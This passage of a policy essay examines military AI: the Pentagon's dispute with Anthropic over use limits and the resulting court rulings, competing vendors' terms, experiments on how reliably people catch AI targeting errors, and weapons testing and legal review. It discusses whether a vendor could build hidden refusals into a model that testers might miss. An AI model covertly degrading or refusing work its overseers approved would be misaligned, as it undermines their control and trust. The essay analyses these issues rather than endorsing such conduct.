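Amodei's definition also leaves unclear whether humans are out of the loop "entirely" if an officer sets the area in which a drone may hunt for tanks. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) noted that the dispute could come down to how each side defined "autonomous". An Anthropic spokesperson told the magazine that the Pentagon's last offer included "legalese" that would let it disregard the safeguards at will.

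### The Pentagon's objection to a company veto

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans and did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons that work without human involvement, DW reported. If so, Anthropic's terms forbidding these uses would have restricted the Pentagon little in the short run. The Pentagon objected to a company having the power to impose them.

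In his January AI strategy, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI services contract. At a meeting on 24 February he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. Three days later he accused the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

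His best evidence was a meeting in December 2025. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic's leaders told officials there that they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. If his account is accurate, this is a serious objection, because a commander can't wait for a supplier to answer the phone during an attack. But the call was a way to loosen a limit that would otherwise have applied without exception. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in military decisions.

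Michael also warned in a memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. In court, the government backed away from this claim and did not challenge the evidence that Anthropic lacked the access to do so.

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. In early March he formally designated the company a "supply chain risk" under two laws. Amodei said the label was reserved for America's adversaries and had never before been applied to an American company.

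The government did not always treat Anthropic as dangerous. Before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions, which would have meant treating it as essential to national security. On 4 March, the day after the designation was signed, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

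### Two designations and two rulings

Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. On 27 August Judge Lin ruled in California that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond first, and had gone beyond the law it cited. That law concerns the risk that an adversary might sabotage or subvert a national security system. She permanently blocked the designation before her, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. But she wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier, so her ruling did not require it to accept Anthropic's terms.

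On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one. According to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from doing work the Pentagon considered authorised. He held that Anthropic's actions matter under the second law, regardless of its motives.

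The judges' views of the technology are compatible, because Lin found that Anthropic cannot access a model after delivery, while Katsas was concerned about restrictions the company might build in before then. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it. These tests should reveal an obvious refusal but could miss a subtle one.

Katsas's reasoning could affect other suppliers, since other AI companies also train their models to refuse some requests. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that he turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. "Every" may be an exaggeration, and the Pentagon would still have to decide to use the law against other companies.

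The case was still open in late November. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the full court will probably grant one, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Meanwhile, the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it, but the September ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

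Replacing Claude took months. The US military used it in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, and in September the Pentagon was still preparing to move its classified work to other models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 20 November, Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*).

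In that interview Michael complained that Anthropic's terms forbid "battlefield management" and weapons development. Both bans are in the company's policy for all users. According to the court, Anthropic had already offered the Pentagon much looser terms, so his complaint doesn't accurately describe the disagreement that ended the talks.

### The terms OpenAI and Google offer

OpenAI announced a Pentagon agreement within hours of the department's break with Anthropic, and the two companies' stated limits look similar. In July, OpenAI said its Pentagon contracts prohibit mass domestic surveillance, the use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems" and "high-stakes automated decisions", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The third ban goes beyond the two that Anthropic insisted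 on.

The Pentagon accepted from OpenAI what it refused from Anthropic. Lin's finding of retaliation suggests that Anthropic's public criticism was part of the reason. The contract wording may be another part. A clause that banned autonomous attacks only where Pentagon policy requires human approval would sound strict but rule out very little, because Directive 3000.09 contains no general requirement for approval. The Pentagon could also loosen the clause further by changing its own policy.

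OpenAI's summary is not enough to tell whether its clauses work like this. It is also unclear how much the verb "direct" covers. Software that picks a drone's target in flight clearly directs a weapon, but software that writes the drone's code or ranks targets the day before may not. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called the safety arrangements in OpenAI's deal "safety theater", but he was a competitor who had just lost the Pentagon's business, so his opinion is weak evidence about what the contract allows.

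Google reportedly removed its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons in 2025. A company can withdraw such a pledge at any time because it made the promise to the public, not to a customer who could enforce it. By June 2026 the Pentagon was testing models from Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI as replacements for Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

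### Whether a weapon maker's promise binds the buyer

Makers of armed drones promise human control more often than they require customers to keep it. The makers of the Drone40, the Altius and the Kargu-2 have all said that an operator stays in control. Such statements bind a buyer only if the sales contract includes them, and arms companies seldom publish their contracts.

Even a binding clause would be hard to enforce. A drone maker can't suspend an account when the drone works without a connection to the company. It could withhold spare parts, software updates and further deliveries, which would matter to an army that loses hundreds of drones a week. But it would first need evidence that soldiers had removed the approval step.

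Palantir holds that it is not responsible for the data underlying Maven. This is reasonable if the customer checks the data, but it means Palantir does not guarantee the quality of the human decision.

### What the June memorandum means for suppliers

In the June 2026 memorandum that ordered a new Directive 3000.09, Trump also instructed national security agencies to ensure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that troops depend on. Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies, including subcontractors. They may make exceptions for up to a year at a time and must report each exception to two of the president's advisers within 30 days.

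A secret off switch would clearly violate this policy, but it is less clear whether a contract clause that only forbids a use would. Anthropic's clause gave it no technical means to stop the Pentagon, although a right to end the licence might count as a way to "prevent use". *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the order broadly, as directed at companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) summarises it more narrowly, as a ban on disabling or degrading important systems without federal approval. Under that narrower reading, the policy could still allow a restriction that the government had accepted in a contract.

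OpenAI published its list of forbidden uses a month after Trump signed the memorandum, which suggests that the administration does not treat every such clause as a violation. But the memorandum also weakens suppliers by ordering agencies to bring in models from several companies quickly, since a supplier's refusal matters much less when a competitor's model is already installed.

### Who should set the limit?

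The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, argues that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* adds that a supplier that can withhold critical technology or attach conditions to it can create a risk even if it intends no sabotage. Voters can't remove the head of an AI company. If the few companies with the best models all adopted the same ban, they would in effect make national defence policy.

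This is a good argument against letting a company approve individual operations, but a weaker one against a restriction the company states before the sale, since the government can refuse the terms and buy elsewhere. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon has the right to choose its contractors and offered to help it switch. The government is most exposed when it already depends on a product and needs months to replace it, as it did with Claude. Having a second supplier ready would reduce that problem.

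Democratic control is a reason for Congress to write the limits, as well as a reason to let the Pentagon choose its own. A law could bind the Pentagon and all its suppliers, whereas a contract covers one company's product. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI.

A supplier has the strongest case for refusing a use when its reason is technical. A company that makes lifting straps can refuse to sell them for loads they can't hold without taking control of the construction site. Similarly, Anthropic may know better than a commander how Claude fails. But customers can't easily tell a real technical limit from a moral objection described as one, so the company should be able to support its claim with tests that others can repeat.

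In the Vals AI study, researchers showed models real satellite photographs of Minab and asked for military targets. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69% of its responses, and in simulated scenes it also marked ambulances and civilians. OpenAI's three models never marked the school. The result supports Anthropic's warning about its own product and suggests that reliability differs a great deal between suppliers. However, one photographed site is far too little evidence to show that any of these models could safely choose targets.

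## How reliably people catch a machine's mistakes

Vals AI tested its models without a human reviewer. If a model marks a school as a military target, an army that requires human approval expects somebody to reject it. How much protection this gives depends on how often reviewers catch such errors:

wrong attacks = proposals × share wrong × (1 − share of errors caught)

If software proposes 1,000 targets with a 10% error rate and reviewers catch half of the errors, 50 wrong targets will still be attacked. Armies sometimes announce how many targets they have struck, but they seldom publish the software's error rate or the share of errors that reviewers catch. Researchers have tried to estimate that share by giving people bad advice and counting how often they follow it.

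### Members of the public with an AI adviser

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft with some features hidden. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Half of the recommendations were wrong.

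People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the share was about 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the machine. The differences are modest, though, and changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake, since half of the advice was right. Participants also had good reason to want help, because in the practice rounds, without time pressure, they averaged only 2.65 right answers out of five, barely better than guessing.

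Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, told participants that they were choosing targets for drone strikes and reminded them that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. After a robot gave its opinion, they answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. Participants were not told that the robot's opinions were random.

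In a laboratory experiment with 135 people, participants changed their identification 58.3% of the time when a robot disagreed with them. In an online version with 423 people, they did so 67.3% of the time. Accuracy fell from 72.1% for first answers to 53.8% after the robot disagreed in the laboratory, and from 65.0% to 41.3% online. The robot had warned participants that it could be wrong. Laboratory participants who changed their answers were still unsure afterwards, rating their confidence at about 48 out of 100.

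Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task does not resemble real military procedures. It tested untrained people's memory and gave them nothing to check the robot's opinion against. That makes it a poor model of an operator watching live video, but a somewhat better one of an officer who sees only a name and a score.

### Cadets and soldiers

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the right answer, wrong advice from the AI persuaded cadets to change their answer in an estimated 8.3% of cases, against 18.2% for the comparison group. The researchers adjusted these estimates for differences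 such as age, sex and practice scores.

These percentages leave out people who had already made the same mistake as the machine, so that its advice merely confirmed their answer. During practice, the cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly and the public 52%. If their first answers in the easier rounds were about as good, then out of 100 wrong recommendations, 23 would match a cadet's own error and 8 would change a cadet's correct answer, leaving 69 caught. The public would catch about 34. If 10% of 1,000 proposals were wrong, the cadets would let through about 31 wrong attacks and the public 66. These are rough estimates based on identifying aeroplanes in pictures.

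West Point's training may explain part of the cadets' advantage. The researchers say they can't prove this, because cadets differ from other young people in many ways. The cadets also took the test in 2025, three years after the public, and had more experience with AI.

People can also reject sound advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected sound advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that algorithm aversion is much more common than automation bias. This comparison probably overstates the difference, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which a cadet already agreed with the machine and had no reason to change anything. It covers 516 cadet trials, about as many as all the easier rounds in which cadets received AI advice.

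*Black Box Warfare* (2026), an Israeli study by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, came nearer to real targeting by using a close replica of an AI system that recommends military targets. Its two experiments involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, Shereshevsky writes in his own summary, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). The gap was largest when a strike would do a lot of collateral damage. The researchers found no automation bias.

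The experiment is good evidence against the view that soldiers automatically trust a machine more than a colleague. But willingness to approve a strike doesn't show how well someone can tell a wrong target from a right one, and a reviewer who distrusts software may reject good and bad proposals alike. The experiment also can't reproduce a war in which superiors demand more targets. Israeli officers have described spending about 20 seconds on each name from Lavender, although Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of such short reviews were probably wrong. Shereshevsky himself urges caution about relying on a single study.

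Australian researchers tested whether labels on a screen affect a decision to shoot (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*). They had 54 officer cadets watch clear video clips and 27 others watch blurred ones. Each cadet played the gunner of a remote-controlled weapon protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. In clips of about 20 seconds, a person appeared with a weapon, a phone or a camera, and the cadet decided whether to shoot. Two-thirds of the clips had labels like those from image-recognition software, and half of those labels were wrong.

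Neither correct nor incorrect labels had a significant effect. Cadets made the correct decision in 77.6% of the clear clips and 69.4% of the blurred ones. Many said they stopped trusting the labels once they noticed a mistake.

Independence from the machine is useful only to people who can see what it got wrong, and the cadets often misjudged what they saw by themselves. Most of these errors came from the clips with an oddly shaped camera. According to the researchers' statistical model, cadets watching a clear clip of someone in military clothing decided correctly about 94% of the time if the person held a rifle, but only 32% of the time if the person held the camera. They would therefore shoot the person with the camera about two times in three, and a correct label made no difference. The samples were small enough to hide a moderate effect, especially in the blurred clips.

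*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of robot and human advisers in military ethical decisions, found that no participant with a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." This is weak evidence about behaviour, because people who defer to a machine may not notice or admit it.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Time pressure is the most obvious cause. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes a commander with 90 seconds to judge a recommendation from software he did not build and cannot fully audit. In the harder rounds of Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, which gave participants less time or hid more of the aircraft, they were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answer after AI advice.

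Automation can also leave fewer people to notice an error. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that an American army corps using Maven did with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. Many of the 2,000 presumably never checked a target, but some could have recognised a building or questioned an old photograph.

Reviewers who rarely find errors will probably check less carefully. A review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. More accurate software can therefore make human review less effective. Suppose a new version halves the share of wrong proposals from 10% to 5%, but reviewers relax and catch 20% of the errors instead of 50%. Out of 1,000 proposals, wrong attacks fall only from 50 to 40. Patriot crews faced this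 problem in combat in 2003, having been trained to trust software that usually worked.

The experiments may also make reviewers look more alert than they would be in service, because mistakes were far more common than soldiers would see with a good system. Half of the advice in the aircraft task was wrong, as were half of the Australian labels.

Reviewers may also see only the evidence the machine selected. War on the Rocks (2026) contrasts this with ordinary automation bias, in which a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the system recommends. If the software has already removed the alternatives, he can't consider them. An analyst might see three phone calls linking a man to a militia but none of the 40 calls about his plumbing business. The analyst could judge those three calls sensibly and still wrongly approve an attack on the man. Rosen and Anderson-Samways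 argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that such software has escaped scrutiny because officials wrongly assume it leaves human judgment intact.

Finally, a reviewer needs independent information to check the proposal against. The law of war requires attackers to verify their targets, and *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* notes that discussion of this duty has focused on the operators' time, knowledge and biases. Those matter, but an officer could have spent an hour rereading the database entry for the school at Minab without learning whether it was accurate.

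### When the reviewer and the machine misread the same image

The figure of 50 wrong attacks assumed that reviewers catch half of all errors, whatever the cause. Some errors are harder to catch because the same thing misleads both the software and the reviewer. Suppose that 40 of the 100 wrong proposals come from misleading images, such as a photograph in which farm equipment looks like a rocket launcher, and that reviewers catch only one in ten of those but half of the other 60. They would then miss 36 of the first group and 30 of the second, for a total of 66 wrong attacks.

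An army might respond by adding a second reviewer. The table shows how many of 100 errors remain, assuming the second reviewer is as good as the first.

| Review | If reviewers catch half of all errors | If 40 errors come from misleading images |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 50 | 66 |
| Two reviewers | 25 | 47 |
| Three reviewers | 13 | 37 |

When some images are misleading, three people reviewing the same photograph miss more errors than two people would in the simpler case. About 80% of the remaining errors come from those images. Replacing one reviewer with someone who has a source on the ground or a recent image from another angle could help more than adding a fourth reviewer.

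Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that reviewers judge independently. A second officer who can see that the first has approved a target may check it less carefully.

### The cost of a wrongful veto

A reviewer could catch every error by rejecting every proposal. The share of errors caught therefore says little without the share of correct proposals that the same reviewer rejects:

valid targets lost = proposals × share right × share of right ones rejected

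Suppose the reviewer who catches half of the 100 errors also rejects 10% of the 900 correct proposals. That makes 140 vetoes, 90 of them mistaken. A commander who looked into the vetoes would find almost two in three unjustified, and might press the reviewer to approve more. Tossing a coin would also catch half of the errors on average, but it would reject 450 of the correct proposals.

The harm from a wrongful veto depends on the weapon. If an officer wrongly takes an ammunition store off a target list, the army can usually attack it another day, but a ship's crew that wrongly stops its Phalanx gun from firing at an incoming missile may not get another chance. Reviewers of planned strikes can therefore reject anything doubtful, but it is much harder to ask that of a Phalanx crew.

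People can also kill the wrong people by disregarding a machine, as the crew of the Vincennes did. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner before the crew shot it down, though the official investigation found only that the system's flight data were accurate.

### Would people do better without the machine?

Defenders of targeting software can fairly reply that people make serious mistakes without it. In one set of results for clips without labels, the Australian cadets decided wrongly about 22% of the time when the footage was clear and 33% when it was blurred. If a machine erred less often than that, a cadet who always followed it would make fewer errors than one who ignored it. Following the machine can therefore be a reasonable policy over many decisions, even if it looks like automation bias in a single case.

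Holbrook and colleagues' results don't refute this, because the advice in their experiments was random and could only have worsened decisions that a useful system might have improved. The experiments show that people can't easily tell useless advice from useful advice when nobody tells them how earlier decisions turned out. This is worrying because soldiers often don't learn whom a strike killed.

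To settle the question, researchers would need to compare trained people working alone, the software alone, and trained people using the software on the same cases, with known answers. They would have to match the workload and error rate of real operations, and count both wrong attacks and wrongful vetoes. The Australian study partly follows this design because it included clips without labels, but its labels were imitations with an artificially high error rate. None of the experiments described here makes the full comparison.

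Even that comparison could mislead if it looked only at error rates, since software also changes how many attacks an army can make. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 targets in a day. Suppose people working alone would add 20 wrong targets to those 100, while only 2% of the software's targets are wrong after review. The software's error rate is much lower, but it would produce 20 wrong targets in 20 days, as many as people would in a year. A fair test should also compare the total harm over a whole campaign.

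Shereshevsky and his co-author Yuval Shany also worry that, even without errors, software removes a restraint on armies, which have often spared lawful targets because they lacked the capacity to find and attack them all.

### What helps reviewers, and by how much

Military education has the most encouraging result of the measures, since wrong advice swayed the West Point cadets less than half as often as the public. But the comparison doesn't show whether their education helped, or which part of it did. The earlier survey also suggests that a brief introduction to AI could backfire, because people with a moderate background in it were the most likely to change their answers.

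Telling users how thoroughly a system has been tested affects how often they follow it. West Point cadets changed their answer in 8.5% of rounds when researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still undergoing testing. Both advisers in the experiment were wrong equally often, so the description made cadets more compliant without making them more accurate, though Kahn and colleagues see the difference as well-judged trust. In service, such a description would help only if the tests had measured how the system performs where soldiers are using it.

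In the Israeli study, more detail about the evidence closed the gap in approvals between strikes that software recommended and those that intelligence officers recommended. According to the abstract, explanations also encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. But closing the gap is an improvement only if the extra approvals were for correct targets, and neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's summary gives a figure for how many were. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations can increase misplaced trust when they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI.

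Designers can also make users think before they see the machine's answer. Holbrook and colleagues suggest a compulsory pause for thought, or advice that appears only on request. They cite a study in which such measures reduced overtrust, but the task was planning healthy meals. In their own experiments, participants had to commit to an answer before the robot gave its own, and most still gave way when it disagreed. Answering first seems to be of limited use when people cannot look again at what they are judging.

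People deferred slightly less often to a machine with a plainer interface. They changed their identification in 65.1% of disagreements with a machine that displayed its opinion in a text box, compared with 67.9% for a talking humanoid robot and 68.9% for a talking machine without a human shape. An army should probably avoid giving targeting software a friendly voice, but should expect only a small benefit.

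The best argument is for independent checking. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review that found the most effective designs make users engage critically with the output and verify it for themselves. For a target list, that might mean showing the reviewer a recent picture from a different source and the evidence against the target. None of these experiments measured how many more wrong targets trained operators would catch with such a display.

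Armed forces could test how reliably their own reviewers catch mistakes by mixing known false targets into the target list during exercises and recording how many false and valid targets each reviewer rejects. The false targets would need to be rare, because reviewers who expect one in every ten files will be more careful than they would be in a war.

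## Testing and legal review before a system is fielded

Planting false targets in an exercise can show how often reviewers catch a mistake, but it doesn't test whether the weapon waits for their answer. Armies are supposed to test that before giving the weapon to troops.

Suppose an army wants to buy a loitering munition whose maker promises that it will not attack until an operator approves the target. Engineers fly it on a test range to learn what it can do and where it fails. Safety specialists check whether it could hurt the people who store, carry and launch it, for example if a stray radio signal armed the warhead. Lawyers decide whether the army could use it lawfully. Senior officials then decide whether to field it. In the United States, they must sign their approval under Directive 3000.09 if the weapon counts as autonomous and no exemption or waiver applies.

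*Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) distinguishes three checks that are often all called "review": the American legal review, the senior review and the testing. All three draw on the same evidence, so a gap in the testing also weakens the two reviews. If engineers flew a munition only over desert, for example, neither the lawyers nor the officials who sign off on it can tell how it would behave in a town.

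Testers and legal reviewers are not there mainly to verify the maker's promise to reserve a decision for humans. Engineers usually test a weapon against a list of requirements, so they will test the human approval step thoroughly if the army put it on the list. If the promise appears only in a brochure or a minister's speech, the weapon could pass every check without anyone having tried to make it act without approval.

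### Article 36

The main legal duty comes from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 36, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The duty covers purchases, so a state bound by the treaty can't simply rely on the seller's assurance that a drone is lawful.

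More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, including Britain, France, China, South Korea, Russia and Ukraine. The United States, Israel and Turkey have not. According to Wood and Hamilton, the US has reviewed its weapons as a matter of policy since 1974, three years before the Protocol existed, and a Pentagon directive now requires these reviews. Israel has said that its military lawyers also review new weapons.

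Under Article 36, each state decides who conducts the review, what evidence they need and how long they take. No outside body checks the result, and the state doesn't have to publish it. Only a minority of the states bound by the article are known to have a formal procedure. Britain and a few others have described how their reviews work, but governments rarely release the reviews themselves. Outsiders therefore usually can't find out whether a buyer's lawyers looked at the automatic modes of a gun like the Super aEgis II, or what they concluded.

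Even a favourable review wouldn't confirm that a person will approve each attack, because the law may not require it. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in a study for SIPRI, conclude that users of an autonomous weapon must be able to foresee its effects reliably, limit them as the law requires, and trace them back to the people responsible. But they find that the law doesn't settle, in general, how much a person has to do. Some governments and experts think that any mix of people and machines is lawful if the effects are lawful, while others think that the law also requires people to make certain judgements. A lawyer who takes the first view could clear the munition with its approval step switched off if tests showed that it rarely hit the wrong target.

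The legal review matters much more for a declared limit if lawyers clear the weapon only for use with human approval. A commander who switched to an automatic mode would then be using the weapon in a way that nobody had found lawful. This would give the limit a firmer basis than a statement in a brochure. It is hard to know how often lawyers attach such a condition, because the reviews are secret.

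Lawyers generally treat a modified weapon as new if the modification significantly changes what it does. Changing a setting from human approval to a human veto seems to qualify, because the weapon then starts the attack unless a person stops it. An army could reply that its lawyers reviewed every mode when it bought the weapon. That would be a good answer if they did, and if the tests they relied on covered every mode.

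### Trying to break the approval step

The simplest test is to show the munition a target, withhold approval and see whether it attacks. Testers should also try harder cases, such as when an operator approves an attack on a tank and cancels it two seconds later, or approves an attack on one truck just as another drives in front of it.

A munition's response to a communications failure is harder to test, because a radio link seldom fails completely. Testers on a range can switch the transmitter off, but a jammer in combat may block some messages and let others through. A munition that behaves correctly with no link could therefore still attack against its operator's wishes if it received the approval but not the cancellation that followed.

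Testers can miss such faults if they examine each part separately. Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, warn that an error in one component can have a "domino effect" on others, and that engineers may struggle to trace the cause afterwards. They recommend that developers keep a record of every autonomous capability in a weapon, covering its known risks, how it interacts with the others, and who is responsible for it at each stage from design to use. They compare this with aviation, where crash investigators examine the aircraft's whole history as well as the pilot's last actions. For the munition, the record would show who decided how it responds when half a message arrives.

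Soldiers also have to use the approval step as its designers intended. Conn and colleagues want developers to write down how users might misuse a system and how to prevent it. A tired crew might approve targets in batches, or leave the munition in an automatic mode because switching back takes too long. Engineers who built the munition are unlikely to do either on a test range, with one target at a time and a supervisor watching.

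Operational testing is meant to catch such problems. Ordinary troops use the finished weapon in conditions as close to combat as the testers can arrange, with noise, bad weather and other work to do. In 1983 Congress created a separate Pentagon office to oversee this testing, so that the services buying a weapon would not be the only judges of whether it worked. The administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. This would presumably mean fewer or simpler tests, and tests of how crews behave under pressure are among the more expensive kinds.

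### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose testers withhold approval 300 times and the munition never attacks. They can't conclude that it never will. If its true failure rate is *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Statisticians often set the upper limit at the failure rate that would give such a clean run only a 5% chance. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives almost exactly 3 divided by *n* when *n* is large, a result known as the rule of three. For 300 trials the limit is about 1%, because a munition that failed 1% of the time would get through 300 trials without a failure only about once in 20 attempts.

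The true rate could be far lower than the limit, or zero. But the trials alone don't rule out a rate of 1%, which could matter over a long war. The table shows how many unwanted attacks the limit would allow if operators withheld approval 1,000 times.

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Unwanted attacks in 1,000 refusals, at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 100 |
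| 300 | About 1% | 10 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 1 |
| 30,000 | About 0.01% | 0.1 |

Lowering the upper limit on the failure rate tenfold takes ten times as many trials. A maker can run thousands of trials on a workbench by holding the munition still and feeding it recorded video, but can't easily fly thousands of sorties against a jammer. A single failure in 300 trials also raises the upper limit to about 1.6%.

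Engineers can examine a weapon's design as well as test it in trials. If a physical switch cuts the current to the fuze until an approval arrives, they can study the circuit and work out what would have to break for the fuze to get current without one. They can also read the software. This evidence is often better than a few hundred more test flights, particularly for a simple part like the approval step. It helps much less with target recognition, because nobody can tell from millions of learned numbers what the software will mistake for a tank.

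The rule of three also assumes independent trials. Suppose the testers got their 300 results from ten days of flying, with 30 approaches a day against the same jammer in the same weather. If a fault would show up on either all of a day's approaches or none of them, they have effectively run ten trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate is about 26%.

The limit also holds only for conditions like those in the tests. If 60 of the 300 trials took place in heavy rain, the upper limit for heavy rain is 5%, however well the other 240 went. If none did, the trials set no limit for those conditions. Conn and colleagues make a similar point about test data, using facial recognition as an example. If the data don't distinguish finely between kinds of people and situations, the results won't show those differences, and more detailed data take more time and money to collect.

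In war, the enemy looks for conditions that the testers left out. Conn and colleagues expect people to respond to recognition software with disguises, camouflage and decoys, as the defenders of Zaporizhzhia already have. A low failure rate on the test range is therefore best read as the rate before the enemy has studied the weapon.

### Ten days for a legal review

On 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo to speed up the fielding of counter-drone equipment. Under the memo, lawyers should generally finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov. Equipment that isn't a weapon, such as a passive sensor, will not need extensive review.

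Ten days may be enough for the legal review of many of these weapons, because a net or a jammer raises fairly familiar legal questions and a small drone carries nobody. The ten days also start only when the lawyers have the required information, so the ten-day target doesn't by itself shorten the testing. Much depends on who decides that the information is complete. A lawyer who thinks that an automatic gun might mistake a light aircraft for a drone will want more test results, while the office buying the gun may insist that the file is already complete.

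Other parts of the memo could affect a declared limit more. The armed services cannot repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a "material change" creates new risk. This rule makes sense if it stops the Navy from repeating the Army's review of the same net launcher a month later. It works less well for software, because officials may not know whether an update creates new risk until someone tests it.

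Under the memo, officials are also to grant interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when testing points to low or manageable risk, so that troops can use a system while others finish the paperwork. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's counter-drone unit. If an official doesn't answer within 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's office. The reported terms don't require officials to explain an approval, so an official with doubts has a reason to approve a request.

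Hegseth argues that delay is also a risk, and that commanders should weigh it alongside the risk of using the equipment. This is hard to dispute for a base under nightly attack. It is less convincing as a general rule for officials, because they can easily imagine the harm from a missing defence beforehand, but may not discover a fault that makes a system shoot down a friendly aircraft until it does so.

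Hegseth issued a corrected version of his counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that components must now send their completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser. The new version also drops a sentence that would have had a deputy general counsel help coordinate fielding reviews. The changes she describes don't affect the 10-day target.

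In the corrected memo, Hegseth wrote that protection against drones "will not be delayed by self-imposed restrictions". The memo covers permission to buy, test and field equipment, and the Pentagon said in October that the original version did not change the rules for using it. The memo is therefore more likely to get weapons to troops with less evidence about whether the troops' approval or veto works than to remove human approval.

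### Advisers who seldom meet

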